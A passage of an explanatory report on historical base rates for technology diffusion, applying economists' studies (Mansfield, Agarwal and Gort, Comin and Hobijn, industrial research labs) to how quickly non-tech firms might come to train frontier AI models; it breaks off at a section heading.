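# How fast frontier AI training spreads from technology firms to other industries: the historical base rates

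## What would have to spread, and how spread is counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available when it is released. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a contract, write computer code, read a chart and carry out steps on a computer, jobs that once required separate programs. Only a handful of companies can train such a model, and nearly all of them are technology firms. Banks, oil companies, carmakers, drug makers and retailers mostly buy from them. Whether and when some of these buyers will train frontier models themselves is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about how fast a difficult technical ability spreads from the few firms that have it first to large firms in other industries.

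### Who trains frontier models now

Companies call their own products "frontier", as OpenAI does in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so a list of leaders needs an outside measure. One is the Intelligence Index, for which the company Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of tests and combines the results into one score. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, as Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) and the Chinese firms Moonshot AI and Z.ai also belong on the list. Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked all four above Google in early September. The order can change within weeks, although a revision of the index may account for some of the movement.

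Computing power is a slower-moving measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much of it five American developers had in use at the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, so that fleets of different makes can be compared.

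| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company, some rented |
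| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own, before SpaceX bought it |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI has to infer them from electricity use and spending. The estimates also leave out Chinese developers. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers in principle, but says it started with the American firms because it knows them better.

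The number of firms that can train frontier models matters to oversight because outside evaluators can work inside five companies far more easily than inside fifty. It also matters to competition because a small group of firms can coordinate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics spoke of a cartel when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed him. The kind of firm matters too. A bank or an oil company might train a model purely for internal use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that outsiders know least about internal models.

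### How developers train a model

A model of this type is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights a little.

Before any of that, people collect examples of text, images and other material, largely from the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and put the rest into a standard form. In pre-training, the network then works through billions or trillions of these examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but does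 not yet behave like a useful assistant.

Post-training adapts a base model for use after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples from one domain, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Human raters sometimes judge the outputs, but mathematics and code can often be checked automatically because the answers are right or wrong. Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training, but much more skilled labour per unit of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when answering. A firm outside the industry that wanted to catch up would therefore have to hire skilled people, however many chips it could buy.

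The run that yields the released model comes at the end of a long search. Developers first try ideas at small scale, check which still work at larger scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this search took most of the research computing budget at all three companies they examined. So both the means to carry out a big run and the knowledge of what to run would have to spread. A follower can pick up some of that knowledge from publications, rumour or studying the leaders' models, and skip part of the search. How much followers save this way is unclear from data on three companies.

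Once training ends, developers connect the model to a chat window, filters, web search and other software, and keep updating it after release. ChatGPT is a system built this way, and it contains several models. Many firms in every industry do this integration work on models they did not help train.

### From scratch, adapted or rented

When a company announces "its own AI model", it may mean any of several things.

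Training from scratch means starting from random weights, not another developer's model. Adaptation means further training of a model that someone else built. It can be heavy, as when a firm continues pre-training on years of its own documents, or light, as with fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Adaptation is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. With rented access, the developer keeps the weights on its servers, and the firm sends requests to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API), and pays by the amount of text processed.

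A firm can train a model from scratch on rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and a carmaker without a single data centre could in principle do the same. The groups are therefore distinguished by whether a firm trains the model. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) sorts companies this way, separating developers for whom training their own models is a core priority from firms such as Perplexity, whose products run on third-party models, and from cloud, chip and data suppliers.

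In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill at low cost. A student that starts from random weights counts as trained from scratch, even though its developer relied heavily on someone else's work. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it can help a firm reach a level that others have passed, but it does little directly to help the firm surpass the best models.

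### What FLOP measures

The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications) that the chips perform during training. It is a total, like the kilometres in a journey. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is the speed. For the common designs a rule of thumb gives the total $C$ from the number of weights $N$ and the number of tokens $D$, a token being a word or a piece of one:

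$$C \approx 6ND$$

The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per weight needed to process a token and the four more needed to calculate how to adjust that weight during training. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this amount carries systemic risk.

Dividing a training run's FLOP by the speed a chip achieves in practice gives the chip time the run needs. Denain and Wu take the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. They assume that pre-training achieves between 15% and 35% of that peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 25%, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 10,000 chips. The same run takes 78 days at 15% and 33 days at 35%,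 so skill in running the chips can halve the chip time needed.

A FLOP count doesn't measure the quality of the data or the method, so two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability. The count for one model also normally leaves out the experiments that came before it.

### Use, reproduction and parity

"The technology has spread" can mean three things. **Use** means a firm employs the technology, whoever built it. **Reproduction** means a firm itself builds the technology to a level the leaders reached earlier. The lag is the time between the leaders reaching that level and the firm reaching it. **Parity** means a firm builds the technology to a level no more than 12 months behind the current best.

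In photography, these measures diverged widely. Around 1860 a portrait studio made its own plates. The photographer coated a sheet of glass with chemicals, exposed it while it was still wet and developed it on the spot. This was the best method of the day, so an ordinary studio was at parity in making plates. Then factories began to sell ready-to-use dry plates, and later film. Photography spread to almost everyone, and studios stopped making their own materials. Today a patient hobbyist can still coat a glass plate to the standard of 1860, which is reproduction with a lag of more than a century and a half, but no studio can make a current camera sensor. Parity among users fell to nothing while use grew enormously, and counting photographs would have captured only the growth in use.

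For AI models, reproduction is measured against a fixed level of capability and parity against the current best, which keeps rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale, put OpenAI's o1 at about 143 in December 2024. A drug maker that trained a model to 143 today would have reproduced that level, whatever OpenAI did afterwards. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a firm that reached the top and then stopped improving its models would lose parity after about a year.

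Twelve months is a generous allowance. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the same index for roughly a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI, so a firm can be several record-holders behind and still pass. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 passes on at least one skill, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that it scores about as well on a cybersecurity version of the index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is also an open-weight model, so a retailer can download it and have a near-frontier model on its own machines the same afternoon. This counts as use by the retailer, not as parity, which is credited to Z.ai.

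### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. Forecasters start from base rates because the details of a particular case tend to make people forget how similar cases usually turned out. Forecasters have to choose the reference class themselves, and most of the answer depends on that choice.

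The base rate for whether a given large bank will train a frontier model within ten years depends on the reference class. For "technologies that large companies came to use", the rate is high, since computers and e-mail reached practically all of them, but using a technology is almost no evidence that a company will build it. For "complex inputs that a company could make or buy", the results are mixed and depend on which inputs are included. The class "companies outside technology that have tried to train large models" matches the bank best, but it is small, and none of its members has had ten years to succeed or fail.

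Between early June and mid-July 2026, the number of developers with a model above 50 points on the Intelligence Index rose from two to six, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). All four newcomers were already training large models, either as their main work or inside a technology giant. Their speed shows how quickly second-rank AI developers can reach the first rank, but not how quickly a company in another industry, such as the bank, could do so.

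Two less obvious choices also affect the measured rate. The first is whether to count firms or industries. If one oil company among 500 large firms in ten industries trained a large model, the rate would be 0.2% by firm but 10% by industry. The second is how cases are selected. People remember technologies that spread and forget those that didn't, so a reference class drawn from memory will nearly always make diffusion look too fast. The best available defence is to define several classes before looking at how their cases turned out, and to trust the answer more where the classes agree.

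### Which firms count as non-tech

This report counts a firm as non-tech if it earned most of its revenue outside software, internet platforms, computing hardware, chips and AI when it began training models. Revenue is a better test than self-description because many kinds of companies call themselves technology companies. We use revenue from when training began because success can change what a firm sells. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents out part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and a firm that sells enough computing capacity will eventually look like a technology firm, whatever its original business.

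SpaceX is the hardest case to classify. It was a rocket and satellite-internet company when it acquired xAI, and it now owns a frontier developer. Counting by parent company would mean that a non-tech firm has already reached parity. Counting by the team that trains the models fits the question better, because the purchase does not show that a rocket company can learn to train models, only that a rich firm may be able to skip the learning. By that count nothing spread, since xAI was an AI company from its first day and only its owner changed.

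Others are disputable for different reasons. Meituan delivers meals but runs on an internet platform, and DeepSeek is an AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. Any count needs one version that includes these borderline firms and one that excludes them, because so few firms are at or near the frontier that reclassifying two or three can change the answer from "never" to "several times already". The industry of an oil producer such as Saudi Aramco is not in doubt, but what exactly it trained is disputed.

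## How fast new technologies have spread between firms and industries

Economists have measured how fast technologies spread since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches plotted how quickly farmers in the American Midwest switched to hybrid corn. Their estimates range from two years to more than a century, largely because the studies use different start and end points. Some measure the time until half the large firms in an industry have bought a machine, others until a rival starts selling the same product, and others until a country first uses the technology. For a bank or carmaker that might train a frontier model, the relevant end point is when a firm from outside the original industry builds the technology itself, which the studies cover least well.

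### The S-curve inside an industry

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how quickly twelve important innovations spread between firms in four American industries: bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Most were heavy equipment, such as the continuous mining machine and the wide strip mill. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, half the firms in an industry were using an innovation 5 to 10 years on average after the first firm used it, and often later. Mansfield wrote in the 1980s, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, that it generally took more than ten years, and sometimes decades, for all the major firms to begin using a new technique.

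To explain the differences, he looked at the firms that had not yet adopted at the start of a period and asked what fraction of them would switch during it. He let that fraction depend on how many others had already switched, on how profitable the innovation was and on how much it cost to install. After some simplification (he approximated the unknown function and dropped its higher-order terms) the number of users follows a logistic curve:

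$$n(t) = \frac{N}{1 + e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number of firms using the innovation at time $t$, $N$ is the number that will eventually use it, $a$ sets the curve's position in time and $b$ sets its speed. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few firms left to adopt. Half of the $N$ firms are using the innovation at $t = -a/b$.

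Mansfield fitted a separate curve to each innovation and then tried to explain why some values of $b$ were higher than others. The relation has roughly this form:

$$b = z + c_1\pi - c_2 S$$

The term $\pi$ is the innovation's profitability compared with the firms' other investments, $S$ is the required outlay compared with the size of the firms, and $z$ varies by industry. Both $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive, so profitable innovations spread faster and expensive ones more slowly. Metcalfe reports that profitability and outlay account for about nine tenths of the variation in speed, and that the durability of the old equipment, the growth of the firms and the business cycle add nothing useful. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the equation uses four industry terms and two slopes to explain only twelve innovations. The direction of both effects is still plausible, and the second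 suggests that anything as expensive as a frontier training run would spread more slowly.

A worked example shows what a value of $b$ means in years. Rearranging the curve gives

$$\ln\frac{n}{N-n} = a + bt$$

When 10% of firms have adopted, there is one user for every nine non-users, and at 90% there are nine users for every non-user. Between these two points, the left-hand side rises by $\ln 9 - \ln(1/9) = \ln 81$, or about 4.39, which takes $4.39/b$ years. That is about 14.6 years at $b = 0.3$ and 7.3 years at $b = 0.6$. Mansfield's own averages fall in this range. In an industry of 25 large firms with one initial user, reaching half in 5 to 10 years requires a $b$ between 0.32 and 0.64, so going from 10% to 90% takes 7 to 14 years.

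$N$ is hard to forecast early in adoption. Long before its halfway point, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so a curve that will level off at ten firms can look just like one that will level off at five hundred. Mansfield could roughly determine $N$ from a list of companies, because every large coal producer could use a better machine for digging coal. No such list exists for firms that will want to train frontier models, so fitting an S-curve to the first few would require assuming $N$, the number the forecast is supposed to estimate.

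Metcalfe has other reservations about the logistic curve. Profitability, price and the number of potential users all change while a technology spreads, because suppliers build more capacity and improve the product, and the older technology often improves too. Many real curves are lopsided, with the fastest growth well before the halfway point. The logistic curve describes how many adopt a technology, which may have little to do with how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use.

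After first adopting a technology, a firm can take as long to use it fully as it took to adopt it. In a later study, Mansfield timed the switch from steam to diesel locomotives at 30 randomly chosen American railroads. Over 70% needed more than eight years to complete it, and 10% needed more than 14, although each would have counted as an adopter from its first diesel engine. Mansfield also found that late starters tend to convert faster than pioneers.

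This evidence reveals little about spread *between* industries, because a brewery, for example, can't use a coal-cutting machine. Romeo (1975), in *Interindustry and interfirm differences in the rates of diffusion of an innovation*, studied numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions and can be used in many industries. This design is better for comparing industries because the same kind of machine was available to all of them, so differences in speed must come largely from the industries and the firms.

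In Mansfield's later review, the industry traits that matter in studies of this kind are the number of firms, their average size, how unequal they are in size, and how much they spend on research and development. Large firms tend to adopt new technology before small ones. Firms that do a lot of research also tend to adopt other people's technology early, he argues, because their researchers can judge it. If that carries over to AI, a drug maker should adopt it sooner than a retailer of the same size. But firms buy machine tools finished from a manufacturer, so every firm in an industry could own one without the industry having learned to make them.

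### The wait for a second maker

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long competing makers took to begin entering the market for 46 major product innovations in the United States, counting from when each product first went on sale. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

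Agarwal and Gort gave reasons to expect either trend before turning to the data. They attribute the fall mainly to knowledge and skills passing more easily between firms, which eroded the first mover's cost advantage, and partly to the growth of markets. Some of the fall may also reflect the shorter time over which newer products could be observed, since a product introduced in 1980 could not have shown a 33-year wait in a paper published in 2001. But that can hardly explain a drop to 3.4 years, because even a product from 1986 had time for a wait several times as long.

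The result measures the time until entry begins, so it reflects only the quickest of all the firms that might have entered. It does not show that rivals in general now catch up in three or four years. Suppose that 20 firms could enter a market, independently of each other, and that each has the same small chance of doing so in any year. If the first enters after 3.4 years on average, the average wait for any particular firm is 20 times as long, or 68 years. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold rise in the number of capable firms would cut the wait for the first entrant from 33 years to 3.3, even if no individual firm became faster. The 68 years is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real firms are neither identical nor independent and often enter in waves, but it shows that a given bank could take much longer to enter than the first firm does.

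Mansfield's review describes an earlier study, by him and his colleagues, of 48 new products from large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They measured the imitator's time from the start of its applied research until its version went on sale. On average, imitators needed about 70% of the innovator's time and about 65% of the money. The times varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the 48 products, so the researchers relied on the innovators' own estimates of what imitation would take.

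This comes close to measuring reproduction, and it shows that the second attempt is not always easy. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. In many of these cases, making related products had given the innovator know-how that its patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

### Countries and cities

The longest lags come from comparisons of countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covered 15 technologies, from ships and railways to computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a standard deviation of 39 years. In the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the average was 45 years.

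The adoption dates are inferred from the shape of a country's usage over time, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity, rather than observed directly. In the model, a technology is a series of improving versions. The first few versions to reach a country add a great deal and later ones add progressively less, so usage climbs steeply and then settles into steadier growth. A country still on the steep part of its curve has probably started recently. This method allows comparisons between technologies as different as steel and the internet, but the estimated adoption lags were precise and plausible for only about two thirds of the technology-country pairs.

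They found that differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries account for 18%. If firms resemble countries in this respect, a forecaster choosing a reference class should focus more on whether frontier models resemble telephones or jet engines than on which firm is adopting them.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo have since extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The average lag is 41 years overall, but it falls from 117 years for mechanical spindles (invented in 1779) to 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. They summarise the trend as a drop from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000. This is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the only two technologies invented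 after 2000 have lags of 7 and 2 years, so the figures for single technologies are safer to use.

The data end in 2023, so a technology introduced in 2009, as 4G was, cannot have a measured lag of more than 14 years, however slowly the last countries adopt it. This cutoff explains some of the shortening in lags, but the fall from spindles to personal computers is too large to be explained this way. The lags also depend on which starting date is chosen, and some are long even for recent technologies. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but battery cars were already on the road around 1900. Solar power took 56 years counted from the silicon cell of 1954.

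Technologies can spread nearly as slowly within one country. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, traced 1,286 technologies through American patents and job advertisements. They searched patents for two-word phrases not used before 1970, such as "cloud computing", and kept those that appear in heavily cited patents and that Wikipedia treats as technologies. They dated each technology from its "emergence year", the first year in which it reaches 100 patents (weighted by citations) and begins five years of growth at 10% or more. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mention one of the technologies, and measured how evenly these were distributed across 917 urban areas.

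Their measure of concentration falls by 18.5% in the first decade. If it kept falling by the same amount each decade, jobs would be evenly spread after about 54 years, in line with their figure of more than 50. This is an extrapolation, because they observed each technology for at most ten years and pieced together the longer history from technologies of different ages.

The study also classified each job advertisement by what it asked the worker to do with the technology. Low-skill jobs using the technology accounted for much of the geographic spread. Jobs in research, development and production stayed in and around the places that had pioneered it, and those places kept an outsized share of the high-skill jobs for about four decades. This is the clearest statistical evidence that the use of a technology spreads faster than the ability to build it.

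These figures measure concentration by place, not by industry. The pioneer locations for machine learning, which emerged in 1994 by this dating method, were New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. If a New York bank set up a machine-learning laboratory, measured concentration would rise even though the technology had spread to another industry. A software firm that moved its laboratory to Ohio would lower measured concentration without taking the technology into a new industry. Job advertisements also stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted, as Kalyani and colleagues point out, which can make old technologies look less widespread than they are.

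### Business use of AI on the same scale

AI has spread among users much faster than any of these averages. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares it with household technologies such as electricity, which took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes, and the telephone, which took about six. Adoption sped up over the twentieth century, and if that trend is extended to 2022, a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. In just under two years, 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly, and about six months later 30% were. The ChatGPT figures count individuals rather than households, but the gap is much too wide for that difference to matter.

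Epoch AI estimated adoption by businesses using card-payment data from the finance company Ramp. By mid-2025 the share of American firms paying for AI products was approaching 40%, after an adjustment for the many technology and finance companies among Ramp's customers. A simple S-curve fitted to these data reaches a little more than half of firms in mid-2026 and about 80% in 2028. In Mansfield's terms, going from 40% to 80% in three years means a $b$ of about 0.6, or a little over seven years from 10% to 90%. That is near the fast end of the range for his coal and steel equipment. The projection is probably high for the economy as a whole, since Epoch AI suspects that Ramp's customers are early adopters even after the adjustment.

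AI seems to be spreading among firms quickly, though not at an unprecedented speed. One reason may be that a subscription requires very little investment, and Mansfield's equation predicts fast adoption when $S$ is close to zero. Training requires an enormous investment, so the speed at which firms adopt subscriptions is a poor guide to how fast training will spread. Paying for AI is also a low bar for adoption, since a company with a handful of subscriptions counts as a full adopter, much as a railroad with one diesel engine did. Only around 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan in April 2025.

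### What the clocks measure

Side by side, the results sort themselves by what the adopter had to be able to do.

| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | 12 innovations, 4 US industries | First firm in the industry uses it | Half the firms use it | 5–10 years on average, often longer | Use |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Country adopts it (inferred) | 47 years, later 45 | Use |
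| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Country adopts it (inferred) | 41 years; 2 for 4G | Use |
| Epoch AI | ChatGPT, United States | Release | 30% of people use it weekly | About 2.5 years | Use |
| Kalyani and colleagues | 1,286 technologies, 917 US urban areas | Surge in patents | Jobs evenly spread | More than 50 years | Use and building, by place |
| Agarwal and Gort | 46 US products | Product goes on sale | Competitors begin to enter | Almost 33 years, later 3.4 | Entry by makers |
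| Mansfield, on imitation | 48 products, 4 US industries | Imitator begins research | Imitation goes on sale | About 70% of the innovator's time | Reproduction |

The last column does not include parity. Most of these studies count a firm as an adopter permanently once it has adopted, so a steelmaker that installs a strip mill still counts twenty years later, even if the mill is badly out of date. A logistic curve also cannot fall, whereas firms can lose parity, as the photographic studios did.

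The closest measure to parity is Fink and colleagues' "usage lag", the number of years since the leading country was at the level another country has reached now. Vietnam in 1994 had the level of personal computers that the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind. One could measure the same lag for makers by finding how long ago the leading firm could build the best engine or chip that a given firm can build now. Repeating this each year would show whether the firm keeps up. None of these studies does this, so past evidence on parity has to come from individual industries, where there are few cases and someone has to choose them.

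### Samples of winners, and entrants from next door

Nearly all of these samples consist of technologies that succeeded. Mansfield chose important innovations, Agarwal and Gort chose major ones, Fink and colleagues chose technologies widely used in both rich and poor countries, and Kalyani and colleagues required a surge of patents. In the imitation study, Mansfield had to exclude unsuccessful products when he tested which products rivals copied within four years. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products in that time. Firms don't copy failures, so the share for all new products must be lower. Averages from such samples measure only how long the technologies that spread took to do so. If 40 of 100 new techniques spread in ten years each and the other 60 never do, the average among the successes is ten years, but a new technique has a 40% chance of spreading within ten years.

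Kalyani and colleagues' list includes less prominent technologies than most lists do, so it gives a glimpse of what selection leaves out. Even among the 1,286 technologies that passed all their filters, the 276 that executives mentioned in more than 100 earnings calls account for about 77% of the job advertisements. Those 276 average 141,634 advertisements each, compared with 1,165 for technologies with fewer than ten mentions, such as the ultrasonic horn. A study of "major" technologies would have kept the prominent ones and lost most of the rest.

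Epoch AI came closer to testing whether adoption has sped up. Its trend uses only household technologies that reached 70% of homes, which excludes the internet because the data stop in 2005. The time these technologies took to reach high levels of adoption fell steeply over the century. The time to reach the first 10% of homes did not fall, and it still showed no trend when Epoch AI included the excluded technologies. The sample is small and covers only consumer goods, but it suggests that adoption has sped up only in its later stages, after a technology has proved itself. Frontier AI training outside the technology sector is at the very start of any such adoption curve, if it follows one at all.

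Leaving out failed technologies biases forecasts of frontier training more than forecasts of business use of AI. Business use has already passed the stage at which most technologies fail, so a sample of successes is a fair comparison for it. Nobody knows yet whether frontier training by banks or oil companies will become common at all. A forecast that uses the table's lags to estimate how likely this is by a given date will therefore be too optimistic, unless the estimate is multiplied by the chance that the practice ever spreads.

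The entrants are also a selected group. Agarwal and Gort's figures do not distinguish between competitors from neighbouring industries and those from distant ones, but they attribute the shorter wait to knowledge and skills moving between firms, which favours firms that can absorb them. Mansfield similarly found that experience with related products often made an innovator hard to copy, and that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to be quick to start producing that industry's products when they are invented elsewhere. AI fits this pattern so far, as the four newcomers of summer 2026 show.

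The size of this bias is unknown without a test that records where every entrant came from and compares the waiting times, but its direction is almost certain. 3.4 years is a reasonable first guess for how soon another AI developer or a large cloud company will compete with a new kind of model, but it is closer to a lower bound for how soon the first retailer will train one.

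## Cases in which other industries learned to build the technology themselves

In three cases, firms learned to build a technology that began elsewhere. American manufacturers of nearly every kind set up research laboratories, which German dye makers had pioneered. A British catering company built a computer for its own offices, and companies in every industry later learned to write programs. Established drug companies took up genetic engineering, which began in universities and small start-ups. All three cases succeeded, so they can show how long the learning took and what made it possible, but not how often it happens.

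### Research laboratories in industry

An industrial research laboratory is a company department whose scientists look for new products and processes, rather than inspecting materials or keeping machines running. Companies could not buy a complete laboratory from a supplier, so they had to hire staff and learn to manage them. This makes the laboratory a closer parallel to model training than the coal-cutting machines in Mansfield's study.

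The German dye makers Bayer, BASF and Hoechst employed groups of scientists from the late 1870s, after an 1877 patent law let them protect their inventions. By 1882 the research laboratory was a recognisable kind of department, according to *The Discursive Legitimation of New Ideas* (Pithan, 2019). In the United States, General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900, Du Pont in 1902, AT&T in 1907 and Eastman Kodak in 1912. The first three were electrical or chemical companies. Kodak sold cameras and film, so it is the best candidate for the first firm from outside those industries that could run such a laboratory itself, although making film is largely applied chemistry.

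The founding dates are less certain than they look. INCOIS's *Industrial research establishments of the USA*, a short set of lecture notes, dates the Pennsylvania Railroad's laboratory, the first on its list, to 1875, Kodak's to 1886 and Du Pont's to 1890. Mowery and Rosenberg point out in *The U.S. research system before 1945* that many factories had laboratories for analysing materials and checking quality long before anyone did research in them. The Pennsylvania Railroad's chemist examined the rails that steel companies supplied. This work differed from that of Bayer's chemists, so the later dates are better for this purpose.

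Laboratory-based invention spread slowly for two decades after 1900. A study of 1.6 million American patents, summarised in Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*, found that the shift came abruptly in the early 1920s. The First World War had exposed how much American industry depended on German chemistry. In 1917 the United States government forced the licensing of German patents, but American companies struggled to make the products from the patents alone. BASF, for example, had kept the catalysts for its nitrogen process out of its patents. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Du Pont and others had to spend heavily on their own research to reproduce German dyes.

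#### What the surveys counted

The US National Research Council surveyed company laboratories by questionnaire from 1920. Its first directory listed 297 companies, and the 1940 edition included 2,264 laboratories, according to Hull (1946), in *Industrial Research Laboratories of the United States*. Arora and colleagues, citing Mowery and Rosenberg, treat both figures as numbers of firms and report a more than sevenfold rise. But Hull's 1940 figure counts laboratories, and one company can have several.

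Arora and colleagues also matched firms to individual surveys, and found 999 firms in 1927, 1,620 in 1931, 1,562 in 1933 and 1,769 in 1938. The 1938 figure is still about six times the number in 1920, but the earliest surveys missed many laboratories, and researchers regard only those from 1927 onwards as complete. Between 1927 and 1938 the number of firms rose by 77%, despite the Depression.

Research staff grew faster than the number of firms. Mowery (1983), in *Industrial Research and Firm Size, Survival, and Growth in American Manufacturing, 1921–1946*, reports that the number of research professionals grew by an average of 12.1% a year from 1921 to 1927, 9.5% from 1927 to 1933 and 14.3% from 1933 to 1940. These rates compound to a nearly ninefold increase in 19 years. By 1946 the laboratories in Hull's directory reported 133,515 employees, of whom 54,321 were scientists, engineers and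 other professionals.

The Council let companies decide for themselves what counted as research and did not check their answers. After the war, large companies were expected to have a research laboratory, and Pithan thinks some firms probably just gave that name to their machine shops and testing rooms. The founding dates are even less reliable because the Council published them only from 1940, so they depend on what companies remembered and leave out many laboratories that had already closed.

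Even so, the differences between industries are large enough to trust. In Mowery and Rosenberg's analysis of the surveys, which Pithan reports, the chemical industry founded a quarter of the laboratories established between 1899 and 1946. The chemical, glass, rubber and petroleum industries together founded about 40%. Makers of instruments, machinery and transportation equipment began founding laboratories late.

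*The Changing Direction of Research and Development Employment Among Firms* (Worley 1962) used the same surveys to identify the 100 companies with the largest research staffs in several years. The table groups the companies by industry.

| Industry | Firms, 1927 | Staff, 1927 | Firms, 1938 | Staff, 1938 | Firms, 1950 | Staff, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 20 | 2,086 | 23 | 6,500 | 23 | 19,692 |
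| Electrical machinery | 9 | 1,413 | 9 | 3,421 | 12 | 16,520 |
| Non-manufacturing, mainly electrical communication | 5 | 2,188 | 7 | 5,359 | 3 | 10,156 |
| Petroleum and coal products | 11 | 1,217 | 13 | 4,915 | 12 | 15,353 |
| Rubber | 7 | 941 | 5 | 2,116 | 4 | 4,108 |
| Transportation equipment | 7 | 619 | 5 | 2,233 | 17 | 23,553 |
| Non-electrical machinery | 11 | 900 | 6 | 1,211 | 5 | 2,660 |
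| Primary metals | 12 | 441 | 11 | 1,956 | 4 | 2,144 |
| Food | 3 | 78 | 6 | 566 | 6 | 2,279 |
| All others | 15 | 604 | 15 | 1,806 | 14 | 7,914 |

The chemical, electrical and communication companies had 54% of the research staff in 1927 and 44% in 1950. Oil companies quadrupled their staffs between 1927 and 1938, and food companies, starting from almost nothing, increased theirs sevenfold. Much of the jump in transportation equipment after 1938 was in aircraft research, and the federal government paid for 84% of the aircraft industry's research and development in 1953–54. Without the government as a customer, the industry's laboratories would probably have grown much more slowly.

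About 1940 is a reasonable date for when most large manufacturers had a laboratory, but it is a judgement, because nobody recorded the year. Among the 200 largest manufacturers, 12 of the 17 chemical companies had research facilities in 1921, and all 14 had them by 1933, according to Mowery. The best evidence for industry as a whole is from Arora and colleagues, who found that 306 of 469 patenting firms, or 65%, had a laboratory at some point between 1926 and 1940. Their sample excludes companies that never patented, which were presumably less likely to have one.

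#### Who kept up

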